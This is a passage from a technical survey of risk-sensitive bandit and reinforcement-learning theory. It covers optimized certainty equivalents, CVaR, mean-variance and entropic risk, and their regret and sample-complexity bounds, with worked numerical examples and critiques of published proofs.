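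The last column shows the trade-off behind regret. Each round on the risky arm loses 0.25, so a long test loses a lot, but after a short one the agent may choose the wrong arm for all the remaining rounds. The best length depends on the lottery's probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

### Successive rejects with an OCE

Ghosh and colleagues adapt an existing method for best-arm identification, successive rejects, to the OCE. The agent has a fixed budget of n draws and removes one arm at a time:

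1. It computes a schedule n_k = (n − K) / (ℓ(K + 1 − k)), rounded up, where ℓ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.
2. In phase k, it draws every remaining arm until each has n_k draws.
3. It computes the plug-in OCE of each remaining arm and removes the worst.
4. After K − 1 phases, it names the one arm left.

With four arms and a budget of 1,000 draws, the first arm eliminated is drawn 158 times, the second 210 times, and the last two 315 times each. Most of the budget goes to the arms that are hardest to tell apart. With two arms there is only one phase, and each arm gets about half the draws. In the example above, a budget of 402 gives each arm 200 draws, and the method picks the wrong arm with probability 0.09.

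The proof starts from the fact that the best arm can only drop out if some worse arm has a higher estimate. For that, at least one of the two estimates must be off by half the gap or more. The concentration bound for a single payoff limits the probability of such an error, and adding up these probabilities over arms and phases gives

P(wrong arm) ≤ 4K(K − 1) exp(−(n − K) G / (ℓD)).

D measures how close the inferior arms are to the best one. It is the largest value of i / min(Δᵢ/2, Δᵢ²/4) over the inferior arms, where i is an arm's rank and Δᵢ is its gap. When all the gaps are below 2, halving them quadruples both D and the budget needed. G depends on the utility function and the reward distributions. The published theorem uses the largest G among the arms and an extra factor of 1 − α, but the proof only establishes the result with the smallest G and without that factor.

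The bound has the right form, but its constants make it very loose. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 whose mean-variance values (with c = 1/2) differ by 0.1, the bound drops below 5% only after more than 40 million draws. A normal approximation suggests that a few hundred are enough. The theorem also requires the same curvature conditions, which exclude CVaR, although the algorithm can run with any OCE. The paper's simulations test only the estimators, so they provide no evidence of how often the bandit algorithm picks the wrong arm.

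### Optimism needs a margin the agent can compute

To keep regret low, an agent can't simply pick the arm with the highest estimate in each round. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of only 0.5, so that the risky arm is better. If a zero turns up among the first 39 draws of the risky arm, which happens with probability 0.55, the estimate falls below 0.5 and the agent switches to the safe arm. It then gets no more data on the risky arm, so it never corrects the mistake.

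The standard remedy is optimism, in which the agent adds a margin to each arm's estimate and picks the arm with the highest sum. The margin is wide for an arm with few draws and shrinks as draws accumulate, so the agent eventually returns to arms it has rarely drawn. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* shows that logarithmic regret bounds for several such algorithms follow from one condition, that the estimates stay within their margins with high probability.

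We can't compute the margin from Ghosh and colleagues' concentration bound, because the bound depends on the best split, which is unknown. Successive rejects doesn't use a margin, because its schedule depends only on n and K.

Other bounds do give a computable margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the slope of u never exceeds L, the Wasserstein inequality of Prashanth and Bhat, together with a standard bound on the error of a sample's distribution function, gives a margin of

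L √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The agent has access to every quantity in this formula. But for CVaR at τ = 0.05, L is 20, so at 95% confidence the margin after 200 draws is 1.9, almost twice the range of rewards. In the original example, the margin takes about 11,800 draws to fall to 0.25, the gap between the arms.

*EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) points out that, for a fixed β, the arm with the highest entropic risk value is the one with the lowest average of exp(−βX). The agent can therefore use a risk-neutral algorithm with −exp(−βX) as the reward. This average still depends heavily on rare outcomes, and at β = 10 the lottery's zero outcome dominates it.

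*Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025) studies risk criteria under which a random mixture of arms can be better than any single arm. This can't happen when the criterion is the OCE of one round's reward. For any fixed η, the OCE expression for a mixture is the weighted average of the expressions for its arms. The mixture's OCE is the largest value of this expression over η, so it is at most the weighted average of the arms' own OCEs and can't exceed the OCE of the best arm.

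### Mean-variance bandits and the cost of switching

Adding up gaps treats every round as a separate gamble. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, instead score the whole sequence of rewards that the agent collects. The score is the variance of the sequence minus ρ times its mean, and lower is better. For single arms, this gives the same ranking as the mean minus c times the variance, with c = 1/ρ. At ρ = 0, only the variance counts. Regret is the agent's score minus that of the best arm played throughout. The paper gives regret per round, and the figures below are multiplied by n to give totals.

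With this definition, switching between arms with different means adds risk. If one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, neither has any variance, but an agent that alternates between them receives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which has a variance of 1/4. In general, the variance of the sequence is the average variance within the arms plus the variance of the arms' means around the overall mean. For two arms whose means differ by Γ, the second part is q(1 − q)Γ², where q is the share of rounds played on one of them. Sani and colleagues call this second part exploration risk.

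The score measures fluctuations within one run, not uncertainty about the total. An agent that picks one of those two arms by coin toss and stays with it has no variance within a run, but its total is either 0 or n. In *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, Vakili and Zhao (2016) consider the within-run score suitable for the volatility of a security, and the variance of the total more relevant to a retirement investment.

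Sani and colleagues propose two algorithms for rewards between 0 and 1. One of them, MV-LCB, is optimistic. It subtracts the margin (5 + ρ)√(log(1/δ)/(2s)) from the estimated score of each arm, where s is the number of times that arm has been drawn, and plays the arm with the lowest result. Unlike the margin from the general OCE bound, this one contains no unknown quantities. When one arm is clearly best, the regret computed from the arms' true means and variances grows no faster than log² n. But when two arms have equal scores and different means, the algorithm keeps switching between them forever. For example, with the arms that pay 0 and 1 and ρ = 0, it splits its rounds evenly and its regret is n/4.

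The other algorithm, ExpExp, tests all arms equally for K(n/14)^(2/3) rounds and then stays with the one that looked best. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the test takes about 160 rounds. Its regret is at most 2K n^(2/3) for any distributions, which is worse than MV-LCB on easy problems and much better on hard ones. Simulations averaged over 500 runs support this. On the hardest pair of arms found for each n, ExpExp's regret per round kept falling as n grew, while MV-LCB's levelled off.

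Vakili and Zhao proved that n^(2/3) is the best possible worst-case rate, a question Sani and colleagues had left open. They also showed that, for any fixed set of arms, regret must grow at least as fast as log n, and that an MV-LCB-type algorithm achieves this rate. A risk-neutral agent has the same logarithmic rate, but its worst-case rate is only √n. Over a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

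The difference comes from how much regret exploration adds. A risk-neutral agent loses little by confusing arms that are hard to tell apart, since each wrong draw adds only the small gap between them to its regret. Under the mean-variance score, a draw from another arm adds variance even if the gap is tiny. Testing for m rounds then adds about m to the regret and leaves gaps of about 1/√m undetected, which add about n/√m over the remaining rounds. These two amounts balance when m is about n^(2/3).

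Switching between arms can occasionally help. Vakili and Zhao give an example with two rounds, ρ = 1 and two normally distributed arms, one with mean 0 and variance 1, the other with mean 1 and variance 2.1. Playing the first arm twice gives an expected total score of 1. Switching to the second arm whenever the first reward is at least 0.5 lowers this to about 0.66, because after a high first reward, the arm with the higher mean is likely to give a second reward closer to it. Over long runs, the advantage over the best single arm is too small to change the growth rates.

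Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits*, replace the margins with random sampling. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean and variance, draws one plausible pair per arm in each round, and plays the arm whose draw is best. They prove logarithmic regret for normally distributed rewards, which violate the tail assumption that Vakili and Zhao use. The constant in the regret bound becomes infinite if an inferior arm has the same mean or the same variance as the best one. In simulations with 15 arms and 30,000 rounds, the method had lower regret than MV-LCB at every risk tolerance tested, from 0.001 to 1,000.

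Zhu and Tan also consider arms whose rewards are either 0 or 1. The mean-variance criterion ranks these arms by their means when c ≤ 1, so risk aversion can change the ranking only when c > 1.

These rates depend on what counts as variance. *Decision Variance in Online Learning* (2018) includes the variance of the agent's own decisions and finds that worst-case regret must then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the agent sees every arm's reward in each round.

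### Heavy tails and the limits of identification

The results so far assume bounded or light-tailed rewards. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020) drop this assumption in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*. Their algorithm looks for the arm with the best CVaR, decides when to stop sampling, and must pick the right arm with probability at least 1 − δ. If the arms can have any distribution, every such algorithm needs infinitely many draws on average.

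For example, an arm that always pays 1 has a CVaR of 1 at τ = 0.05. If it instead pays −50,000 with probability one in a million and 1 otherwise, its CVaR falls to about 0, but the chance of seeing the loss in 1,000 draws is only about 0.001. For any larger number of draws, a rarer and worse loss would lower the CVaR as much and be just as unlikely to appear.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore require the average of |X|^(1+ε) to be at most B, where ε and B are positive numbers that the agent knows. Under this bound, the rarer an outcome is, the less it can lower the CVaR. With ε = 1 and B = 2, for example, a one-in-a-million outcome of the arm above can't be worse than about −1,000, so it can lower the CVaR by only 0.02.

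The agent can't learn B from the data, since two nearly identical distributions can have very different moments. The paper suggests estimating the moment from historical data and adding a generous margin, but says this may occasionally fail. A quantile needs no such restriction, because a very unlikely outcome barely changes it, however bad that outcome is.

The number of draws also has a lower bound,

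expected draws ≥ (1/V) log(1/(4δ)),

where V is the information that one draw provides under the best division of draws between the arms. To find V, an imagined opponent replaces the true distributions with others under which a different arm is best, and makes them as hard to distinguish from the truth as possible. Relative entropy measures how hard that is.

When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the opponent's best choice is to lower the risky arm's chance of a zero reward from 0.02 to about 0.0105 and give the safe arm about a 0.0035 chance of one. Both arms then have a CVaR of 0.79. This makes V about 0.0035, so an agent that wants 95% confidence needs at least 460 draws on average. It should use about 44% of them on the safe arm, because it doesn't know that this arm is safe and has to look for rare bad outcomes there too.

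The algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly solves the opponent's problem for the observed frequencies and uses the solution to divide its draws among the options. It stops when the evidence against every alternative exceeds log((K − 1)/δ) + 5 log(n + 1) + 2. As δ tends to zero, the ratio of its expected number of draws to the lower bound tends to 1.

At ordinary confidence levels, the term 5 log(n + 1) dominates the threshold. In the two-arm example, evidence accumulating at the rate V reaches the threshold for 95% confidence only after about 15,000 draws, over 30 times the lower bound. The paper's main experiment used three heavy-tailed arms, CVaR at τ = 0.4 and 1,000 runs. The average number of draws was close to the lower bound, especially after adjusting for the extra terms in the threshold. In further experiments, the number of draws was sensitive to B.

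Ahmadipour and Garivier extend this approach to entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). For a reward, EVaR at level τ is

the largest value over β > 0 of (entropic risk at β) − (1/β) log(1/τ).

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level τ is the lowest average that can result from changing the outcome probabilities, if the relative entropy of the change is at most log(1/τ). Entropic risk adds a penalty for every change, while EVaR allows changes up to this limit without penalty. EVaR never exceeds the CVaR at the same level and can be far lower. For the lottery at τ = 0.05, the probability of a zero can rise to about 0.87, so the EVaR is 0.13, compared with a CVaR of 0.6.

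The shortcut for entropic risk doesn't work here, because the best β differs from arm to arm and depends on the unknown distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ahmadipour and Garivier prove a lower bound of the same form as for CVaR and give an algorithm that matches it as δ tends to zero. Its stopping threshold contains 3 log(n + 1) instead of 5 log(n + 1). The main text reports no experiments.

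Both papers also identify cases in which the choice of risk measure doesn't change which arm is best. If all arms belong to the same one-parameter exponential family, such as lotteries that pay either 0 or 1, the arm with the best mean also has the best CVaR and EVaR. The agent can then use a risk-neutral algorithm, which doesn't have to estimate the tail.

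## Applying the risk measure at every step

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit, an action also affects which state comes next, so the agent needs the value of each state. Under the recursive OCE, these values satisfy the Bellman equation with the OCE in place of the average. The learner has to estimate an OCE for every state-action pair, and an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. The effect of these errors depends on how the learner gets its data.

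### Why the current state is enough

The Bellman equation remains valid partly because the OCE is monotone, meaning that raising the value of a next state never lowers the OCE. So whatever the agent does now, it does best by acting optimally afterwards, and it can choose the best action for each state separately.

The other property is that adding a constant to every outcome shifts the OCE by that constant. The rewards the agent has already collected are such a constant. They change the value of every action equally, so an optimal policy can ignore them. In a discounted problem, the policy depends only on the current state, and in an episode of fixed length it also depends on the number of steps left. The static objective instead sets a single split η for the whole episode, so the rewards collected so far determine how much debt remains, which can change the best action.

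The same properties make value iteration converge. If two sets of values differ by at most d in every state, their OCEs also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces that bound to γd. Mortensen and Talebi start every value at H/2, the middle of the possible range, and need log(H/(2ε)) / log(1/γ) rounds to get within ε of the solution. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 16 rounds.

### Why the recursive objective is more cautious

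Suppose a helicopter's controls fail with probability 0.1, and after a failure it crashes with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for a completed flight and 0 for a crash. The overall chance of a crash is 0.01, so the static CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. The recursive CVaR is 0. After the controls fail, the worst 5% of outcomes are all crashes, so that state has value 0. At the start, the worst 5% of outcomes are all control failures, so the starting value is also 0. If staying on the ground gave a certain reward of 0.5, the agent would fly under the static objective and stay on the ground under the recursive one.

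Under the static objective, the imagined opponent who alters the probabilities can multiply the chance of a crash by at most 20. Under the recursive objective, the opponent can multiply by up to 20 at each of the two steps, or up to 400 in total, which is more than enough to make the crash certain.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also use an unmanned helicopter as an example. They recommend recursive CVaR where a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage, as in clinical treatment, and static CVaR where bad outcomes are harmful but not fatal, as in finance.

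### Value iteration with a simulator

Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm, MB-OCE-VI, adapts the simulator method for risk-neutral agents. It builds the same kind of model from N draws per state–action pair, but runs value iteration with the OCE instead of the average. It returns the resulting values and the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state.

For value learning, a sufficient total number of samples is

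32γ² · SA · u(−H)² · H²/ε² · log(8γ · SA · u′(−H) · H²/(δε)),

where H is the effective horizon and u′ is the slope of the utility function. The May 2026 preprint by Mortensen and Talebi leaves δ out of the logarithm, which would make the number of samples independent of how often the learner may fail. The version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* includes it.

Learning a policy takes more samples than estimating values, because small value errors can add up to a larger loss for the resulting policy. At γ = 0.9 the values must be 18 times as accurate, which takes about 18² = 324 times as many samples. In general, the bound for policy learning grows like SA · u(−H)² · H⁴/ε².

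### How u(−H) measures difficulty

These bounds depend on the risk measure mainly through u(−H), the utility of the largest possible debt. The agent incurs this debt when it sets aside the highest possible value, H, and then reaches a state with value zero.

The size of u(−H) also limits how much a rare disaster can lower the OCE. If a sure value of H becomes 0 with probability p, an agent that keeps η = H gets H + p · u(−H), so the OCE falls by at most p · |u(−H)|. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) uses the same constant to bound how far apart the OCEs of any two distributions on this range can be, with p replaced by the largest gap between their cumulative probabilities.

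| Risk measure | Size of u(−H) at γ = 0.9 | Its square, relative to the mean | Size of u(−H) at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 60 | 36 | 5,100 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.05 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Entropic risk at β = 1 | about 22,000 | about 4.9 million | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

At γ = 0.9, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing everything lowers the mean by 0.0001 and the entropic risk value by 0.2. A learner must therefore detect an event this rare to estimate the risk value to within 0.1.

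The ranking depends on the horizon H because u(−H) grows in proportion to H for CVaR but like H² for mean-variance. Mean-variance has the larger value once H exceeds 38.

The bound is loose even for the mean, where u(−H) = −H. It grows like H⁴ for value learning and H⁶ for policy learning, while the optimal rate is H³ for both. For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula for value learning gives about 2 billion samples for the mean and 970 billion for CVaR. For the mean, the looseness comes from the analysis, since the algorithm is known to be optimal in that case.

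### Where the bound comes from

The proof first bounds how much a model error can change the values. Suppose that computing the OCE of the true optimal values V* from the sample frequencies gives an error of at most e for every state and action. Each learned value then has an error of at most γe from the current step, plus γ times the largest error at the next step. Solving for the largest error gives a bound of γe/(1 − γ), or 9e at γ = 0.9. The published proof writes out only the case in which the learned values are too low, but this argument also applies when they are too high, with the same constants.

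To bound e, it is enough to show that the sample average of u(V*(s′) − η) is close to its true average for every η between 0 and H, because the OCE is a maximum over η.

For a single fixed η, Hoeffding's inequality does this. It limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded terms is far from its expected value:

P(error above e) ≤ 2 exp(−N e² / (2u(−H)²)).

This is why the bound contains u(−H)². The inequality applies only if V* doesn't depend on the sample, and it doesn't, because V* belongs to the true MDP. The proof allows for terms between u(−H) and −u(−H), a range twice as wide as needed. Xu and colleagues show that the terms span at most |u(−H)| for a fixed η. Using that range would make the sample bound four times smaller.

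The η with the largest error depends on the sample, however, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. The proof therefore applies the inequality to a grid of fixed values of η. Because the slope of u is at most u′(−H) in the relevant range, the error changes little between neighbouring grid points. For CVaR at τ = 0.05, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, 3,600 grid points about 0.003 apart are enough.

Finally, a union bound adds up the failure probabilities over all grid points and all state–action pairs. With 500 pairs there are 1.8 million possible failures, so each may have a probability of at most δ/1,800,000. Since N grows only logarithmically with the number of possible failures, the grid and the union bound together make N about five times as large as for one pair and one η.

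Much of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the terms but not on their variance. For CVaR, the terms at the best split can be as low as −200, but they are negative with probability at most 0.05, so their variance is at most 2,000, far below 200² = 40,000.

### What the lower bounds leave open

To show how many samples any algorithm needs, Mortensen and Talebi use states with a single random transition. With probability p it leads to a state that pays 1 forever, and otherwise to one that pays 0 forever. The learner has to distinguish two nearly equal values of p, and do so for many state–action pairs. For every utility function that is finite everywhere, they prove that value learning needs at least about

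SA · Φ/ε² · log(SA/δ)

samples when ε is small, where Φ is a positive number that depends on u and H. The bound for policy learning has log(S/δ) instead. The upper bounds therefore have the right dependence on S, A, ε and δ, up to logarithms.

The theorem doesn't specify how Φ grows with H, but we can calculate it for mean-variance with c = 1/2. In the hardest case, p = 1 − 1/H and Φ is about H³/4. The upper bounds for this criterion grow like H⁶ for value learning and H⁸ for policy learning, so a wide gap remains.

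For utilities with a kink at 0, such as CVaR's, the paper states a more explicit lower bound, roughly SA · u(−H)²/ε². The proof doesn't support this bound for small τ. It requires the best split to be η = H, which for CVaR means that the bad state has a probability of at most τ, but it then sets this probability to (1 − τ)/2, which is 0.475 at τ = 0.05. The CVaR is then 0 and stays at 0 when the probability changes slightly, so there is no difference in CVaR for the learner to detect. Setting the probability to τ fixes the argument but multiplies the bound by a factor of order τ.

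Mortensen and Talebi expect that both the upper and lower bounds can be improved. For CVaR and entropic risk, specialised analyses already give tighter upper bounds than the general one.

### Learning online with OCE-VI

Without a simulator, the agent only sees the states it reaches. Xu and colleagues study this problem over K episodes of H steps, with known rewards and unknown transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. Their algorithm, OCE-VI, is optimistic, like the bandit algorithms that add a margin to each estimate. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step and computes

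Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + OCE(V(s′)) + bonus,

using the frequencies observed so far. The agent then follows the actions with the highest Q for the whole episode and updates its counts. At step h, for an action it has tried n times in that state, the bonus is

|u(−(H − h))| · √(2 log(SAHK/δ)/n).

The algorithm caps Q at H − h + 1, the most the agent could still earn, and gives untried actions this value.

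The bonus must ensure that the estimated values are never too low, which is easier than controlling errors in both directions. If the estimate is too low, it is also too low at the true best split η*. Since η* is a fixed number, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a grid.

A more risk-averse agent gets a larger bonus. A utility function that lies below another everywhere penalizes every debt more, and the bonus grows in proportion. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the bonus alone exceeds the cap at the first step until the agent has tried an action about 41 times for the mean, 1,240 times for mean-variance with c = 1/2, and 16,400 times for CVaR at τ = 0.05. Until then, the data don't affect the action's value. For entropic risk at β = 1, this takes 33 million tries, more than there are episodes, so the agent never learns anything about its first action.

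A more risk-averse agent explores more because it gives more weight to rare bad outcomes, and a few good experiences provide little information about those. It has to try an action more often before ruling it out or relying on it, and therefore repeatedly takes risky actions while it learns. A regret bound limits the total shortfall but doesn't make individual episodes safe. Xu and colleagues note that a tighter bonus might depend on the utility differently, but leave this open.

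### Why rare bad states count more

The analysis bounds the regret by tracking the gap between the optimistic value and the true value of the policy in use. At each step, this gap consists of the estimation error at the current state and the effect of the gap at the next state. For a risk-neutral agent, that effect is the average gap over the possible next states.

The OCE isn't an average, but it is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent. Xu and colleagues use this to show that the second part is at most an average under altered probabilities,

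B(s′) = P(s′) · u′(V(s′) − η),

where V is the true value under the current policy and η is its best split. This is the change of measure. B is the distribution the imagined opponent would choose, with more weight on bad states.

Under the recursive objective, this reweighting happens at every step. Suppose the agent can reach a state only after three unlucky transitions in a row, each with probability 0.02. It reaches that state with probability 0.000008, or about 8 times in a million episodes. Under CVaR at τ = 0.05, each unlucky transition counts with probability 0.4, so the state has a weight of 0.4³ = 0.064. An estimation error there counts 8,000 times as much as it would if the state were weighted by its actual probability, and the error is likely to be large because the agent has little data from that state.

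The factor of 8,000 is 20³, the product of the slopes at the three steps. In general, the altered probability of reaching a state at step h can exceed the true one by up to

W_h = u′(−(H − 1)) · u′(−(H − 2)) · … · u′(−(H − h + 1)).

The regret bound combines these weights with the visit counts through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which leaves only the square root of W_h. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected regret of OCE-VI is at most

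the sum over steps h of |u(−(H − h))| · S · √(W_h · A · K).

Liang and Luo cover a broader class of risk measures, for which this change of measure isn't available. They bound how much each step can amplify an error and multiply these factors, so their bound contains W_h itself instead of its square root. For OCEs, one of their two algorithms reduces to OCE-VI, so the better bound applies to it. They also prove that for a fixed MDP, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, with a constant that increases as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks.

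Their other algorithm makes the model optimistic by shifting the estimated transition probabilities towards better states. They tested both algorithms on a small problem with five actions, five steps and 10,000 episodes. Four of the actions lead with equal probability to a state that pays 1 or one that pays 0. The fifth nearly always leads to a state that pays 0.4, and is best under CVaR at τ = 0.05. Over five runs, a risk-neutral algorithm kept choosing badly, while both risk-sensitive ones learned, and the one with the optimistic model had lower regret. The problem is too small to show what happens when a long series of unlucky transitions leads to an important state.

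### Mean-variance and the exponential gap

For the recursive mean-variance criterion with weight c, Xu and colleagues give the first regret bounds. The upper bound grows like

(1 + 2cH)^((H − 1)/2) · (H² + cH³) · S√(AK),

and the lower bound they state is of order (H + cH²/4) · √(SAHK). Both contain √(AK), so the dependence on the number of actions and episodes is right. The upper bound has an extra factor of √S because the proof has to control the OCE of the estimated values, which depend on the same data as the estimated probabilities. The simulator proof avoids this by working with the fixed values V*.

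The upper and lower bounds differ most in H, which is in the exponent of only the upper bound. The upper bound is large even as a sum over steps, which is much smaller than the simplified formula above. For c = 1/2 and H = 10, this sum is 12,500 · S√(AK), compared with 45 · S√(AK) for the mean. Regret cannot exceed KH. With 100 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the mean-variance bound drops below this trivial limit only after about 78 billion episodes, while the bound for the mean does so after about a million.

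The stated lower bound also needs a correction when cH exceeds 4, because its derivation then uses the utility function's quadratic expression in a region where the function is flat. For these longer horizons, choosing other constants in the same theorem gives a bound of order √c · H^1.5 · √(SAHK).

More basically, the hard MDPs behind the lower bound contain only one random transition, so the weights can't multiply. For CVaR, Du and colleagues use a chain of random transitions. Each state leads to the next with probability slightly above τ, and the agent's action matters only in the last state. The next state makes up the entire worst τ fraction of outcomes, so a mistake in the last state lowers the value at the start by the full amount. With four transitions of probability 0.1, the agent reaches the last state only once in 10,000 episodes on average. Du and colleagues prove that on some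 MDPs every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AK/τ^(H−1)), so no algorithm for CVaR can avoid exponential growth in H on those MDPs.

A similar chain works for mean-variance with c = 1/2. Let each transition be a coin toss, where tails leads to the next state in the chain and heads leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the end. The flattened utility counts every surplus above 1 as 1/2, so the OCE of the toss is the value of tails plus 0.5 as long as the value of heads is at least 2 higher. A shortfall in the value of the last state again lowers the value at the start by the same amount. With 20 tosses, the agent reaches the last state about once in a million episodes, and every further toss doubles the time it takes to learn the right action there. Regret that grows exponentially with H is therefore unavoidable for mean-variance too, although the upper bound grows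 even faster.

Regret bounds describe the worst case. On randomly generated MDPs, Xu and colleagues found that OCE-VI could outperform algorithms designed for entropic risk, even though those algorithms have better bounds.

### Why a simulator avoids the product of slopes

A learner with a simulator can draw as many samples from the last state of the chain as from any other state, without first getting 20 tails in a row.

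Applying the risk measure at every step changes how errors spread. The altered probabilities B still favour bad states, but they add up to 1. If the error is at most d in every state, its average under B is also at most d, however uneven the weights are. Each step back therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and the slopes never multiply. Online, errors are largest in the states the agent rarely visits, which can be the states with the most weight under B.

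For mean-variance, the simulator reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in H to at most H⁸. The factor u(−H)² remains because the learner still has to estimate the OCE at each step. For entropic risk, that factor grows exponentially with H, so the number of samples needed is still exponential even when every state is sampled equally.

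## Applying the risk measure once, to the total reward

Under the static OCE, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, so there is no Bellman equation over the original states.

### Why the agent needs a memory

Wang and colleagues show this with a two-step episode. The first step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The objective is CVaR at τ = 0.25, the average total reward over the worst quarter of episodes.

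| Choice after a first reward of 0 | Choice after a first reward of 1 | Totals and their probabilities | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Sure 0.5 | Sure 0.5 | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Sure 0.5 | Gamble | 0.5 (1/2), 1 (1/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Sure 0.5 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

In the last row, the worst quarter of episodes consists of the eighth that end with 0 and another eighth that end with 1.5, so the CVaR is 0.75. After a first reward of 0, taking the sure 0.5 would make half of all episodes end with only 0.5, while with the gamble most of them end with 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the sure 0.5 guarantees a total of 1.5, and the gamble could leave the agent with 1.

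The state at the second step is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state can't follow the last row. Choosing randomly between the two actions doesn't help either, because the OCE of a random mixture is at most the weighted average of the separate OCEs.

### A plan that stops looking best

Suppose the first reward is 0 and the agent now applies the same CVaR to what remains. The worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0, while the sure reward's CVaR is 0.5. The agent would drop its plan and take the sure reward. This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best at the start is no longer best by the same criterion later.

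The agent's preference changes because the worst quarter is now a different set of episodes. Under the original plan, one eighth of all episodes have a total of zero, in exchange for a higher total in the others. Once the first reward is 0, that eighth makes up a full quarter of the episodes still possible. An agent that re-evaluates at this point always takes the sure reward, and its CVaR measured from the start is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

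Many practical algorithms have this problem. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the remaining reward, and at each step its risk-sensitive versions usually pick the action whose distribution has the best risk value. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't match any Bellman equation and can fail to converge in some MDPs.

The recursive objective is consistent because it evaluates every later step by the criterion the agent will use at that step. In this example, it also leads the agent to take the sure reward both times. This caution at each step lowers the worst quarter of totals.

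### Adding a budget to the state

The remedy is to give the agent a target b for the total reward, called its budget, and subtract each reward from the budget as it arrives. In place of these rewards, the agent receives only u(last reward − remaining budget) at the last step. The remaining budget is b minus the earlier rewards, so this equals u(R − b), where R is the total reward.

For a fixed b, maximising the average payment is a risk-neutral problem in an MDP whose state is the pair of original state and remaining budget. A policy that looks only at this pair is therefore optimal. The best b follows from three lines:

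best static OCE = max over policies and b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }

= max over b of { b + max over policies of E[u(R − b)] }

= max over b of { b + V(s₁, b) }.

The first line is the definition of the static OCE, with the split η renamed b. The second swaps the two maximisations, which never affects the result. In the third, V(s₁, b) is the best average payment from the first state s₁ with budget b.

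In the example, u multiplies every shortfall by 4. Suppose b = 1.5. After a first reward of 0, the gamble falls short of the target by 1.5 with probability 0.25, so its average penalty is 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5. The sure reward always falls short by 1, so its penalty is 4. After a first reward of 1, the budget is 0.5. The sure reward meets it exactly, while the gamble has an average penalty of 0.5. The agent therefore gambles only after a first reward of 0, and the value is 1.5 − ½ × 1.5 = 0.75.

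| Starting budget b | b + V(s₁, b) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.25 |

The table has a second, lower peak at b = 0.5. For a single policy the expression is concave in b, but the maximum over policies may not be. An agent that improves b in small steps can therefore stop at the lower peak, so it has to search the whole range of b.

The budget also removes the inconsistency. The target stays fixed during the episode, so the policy that was best at the start remains best for the reward still to come.

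Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this construction for CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extended it to every OCE. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of enlarging the state back at least to 1977, when a paper on maximising expected utility proposed a "summary space". Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use an extended state for discounted problems that never end. Another construction for CVaR tracks the risk level instead of the accumulated reward. Chávez and Li report in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) that later work showed the equations for this construction hold only for evaluating a given policy, not for finding the best one.

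Optimizing entropic risk doesn't require the budget when rewards are undiscounted. Its utility is exponential, so changing the budget multiplies the exponential term by the same factor for every action, and their ranking doesn't change.

Under CVaR, reward beyond the agent's target adds no utility, so once the agent has reached the target, all actions are equally good. Wang and colleagues show that a weighted average of the mean and CVaR is also an OCE. Its utility keeps increasing beyond the target, so the agent keeps trying to earn more.

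### Why the budget adds few samples

The budget can take any value in a range, so the enlarged MDP has infinitely many states. The agent does not have to learn about each one separately, because the budget changes by a known rule and only the transition probabilities of the original MDP are unknown. Each observed transition is therefore informative for every budget.

Chávez and Li use this to bound the number of samples a learner with a simulator needs. They also spread the final reward over the episode. When an agent that has collected x receives r, its modified reward is u(x + r − b) − u(x − b), the change in utility. (They work with costs, so their signs are flipped.) The modified rewards add up to u(R − b) minus a constant, so the objective is again the average of a plain sum. The random fluctuations at separate steps then partly cancel, as they do for a risk-neutral agent.

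For H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes about

SA · L² · H⁴ / ε²

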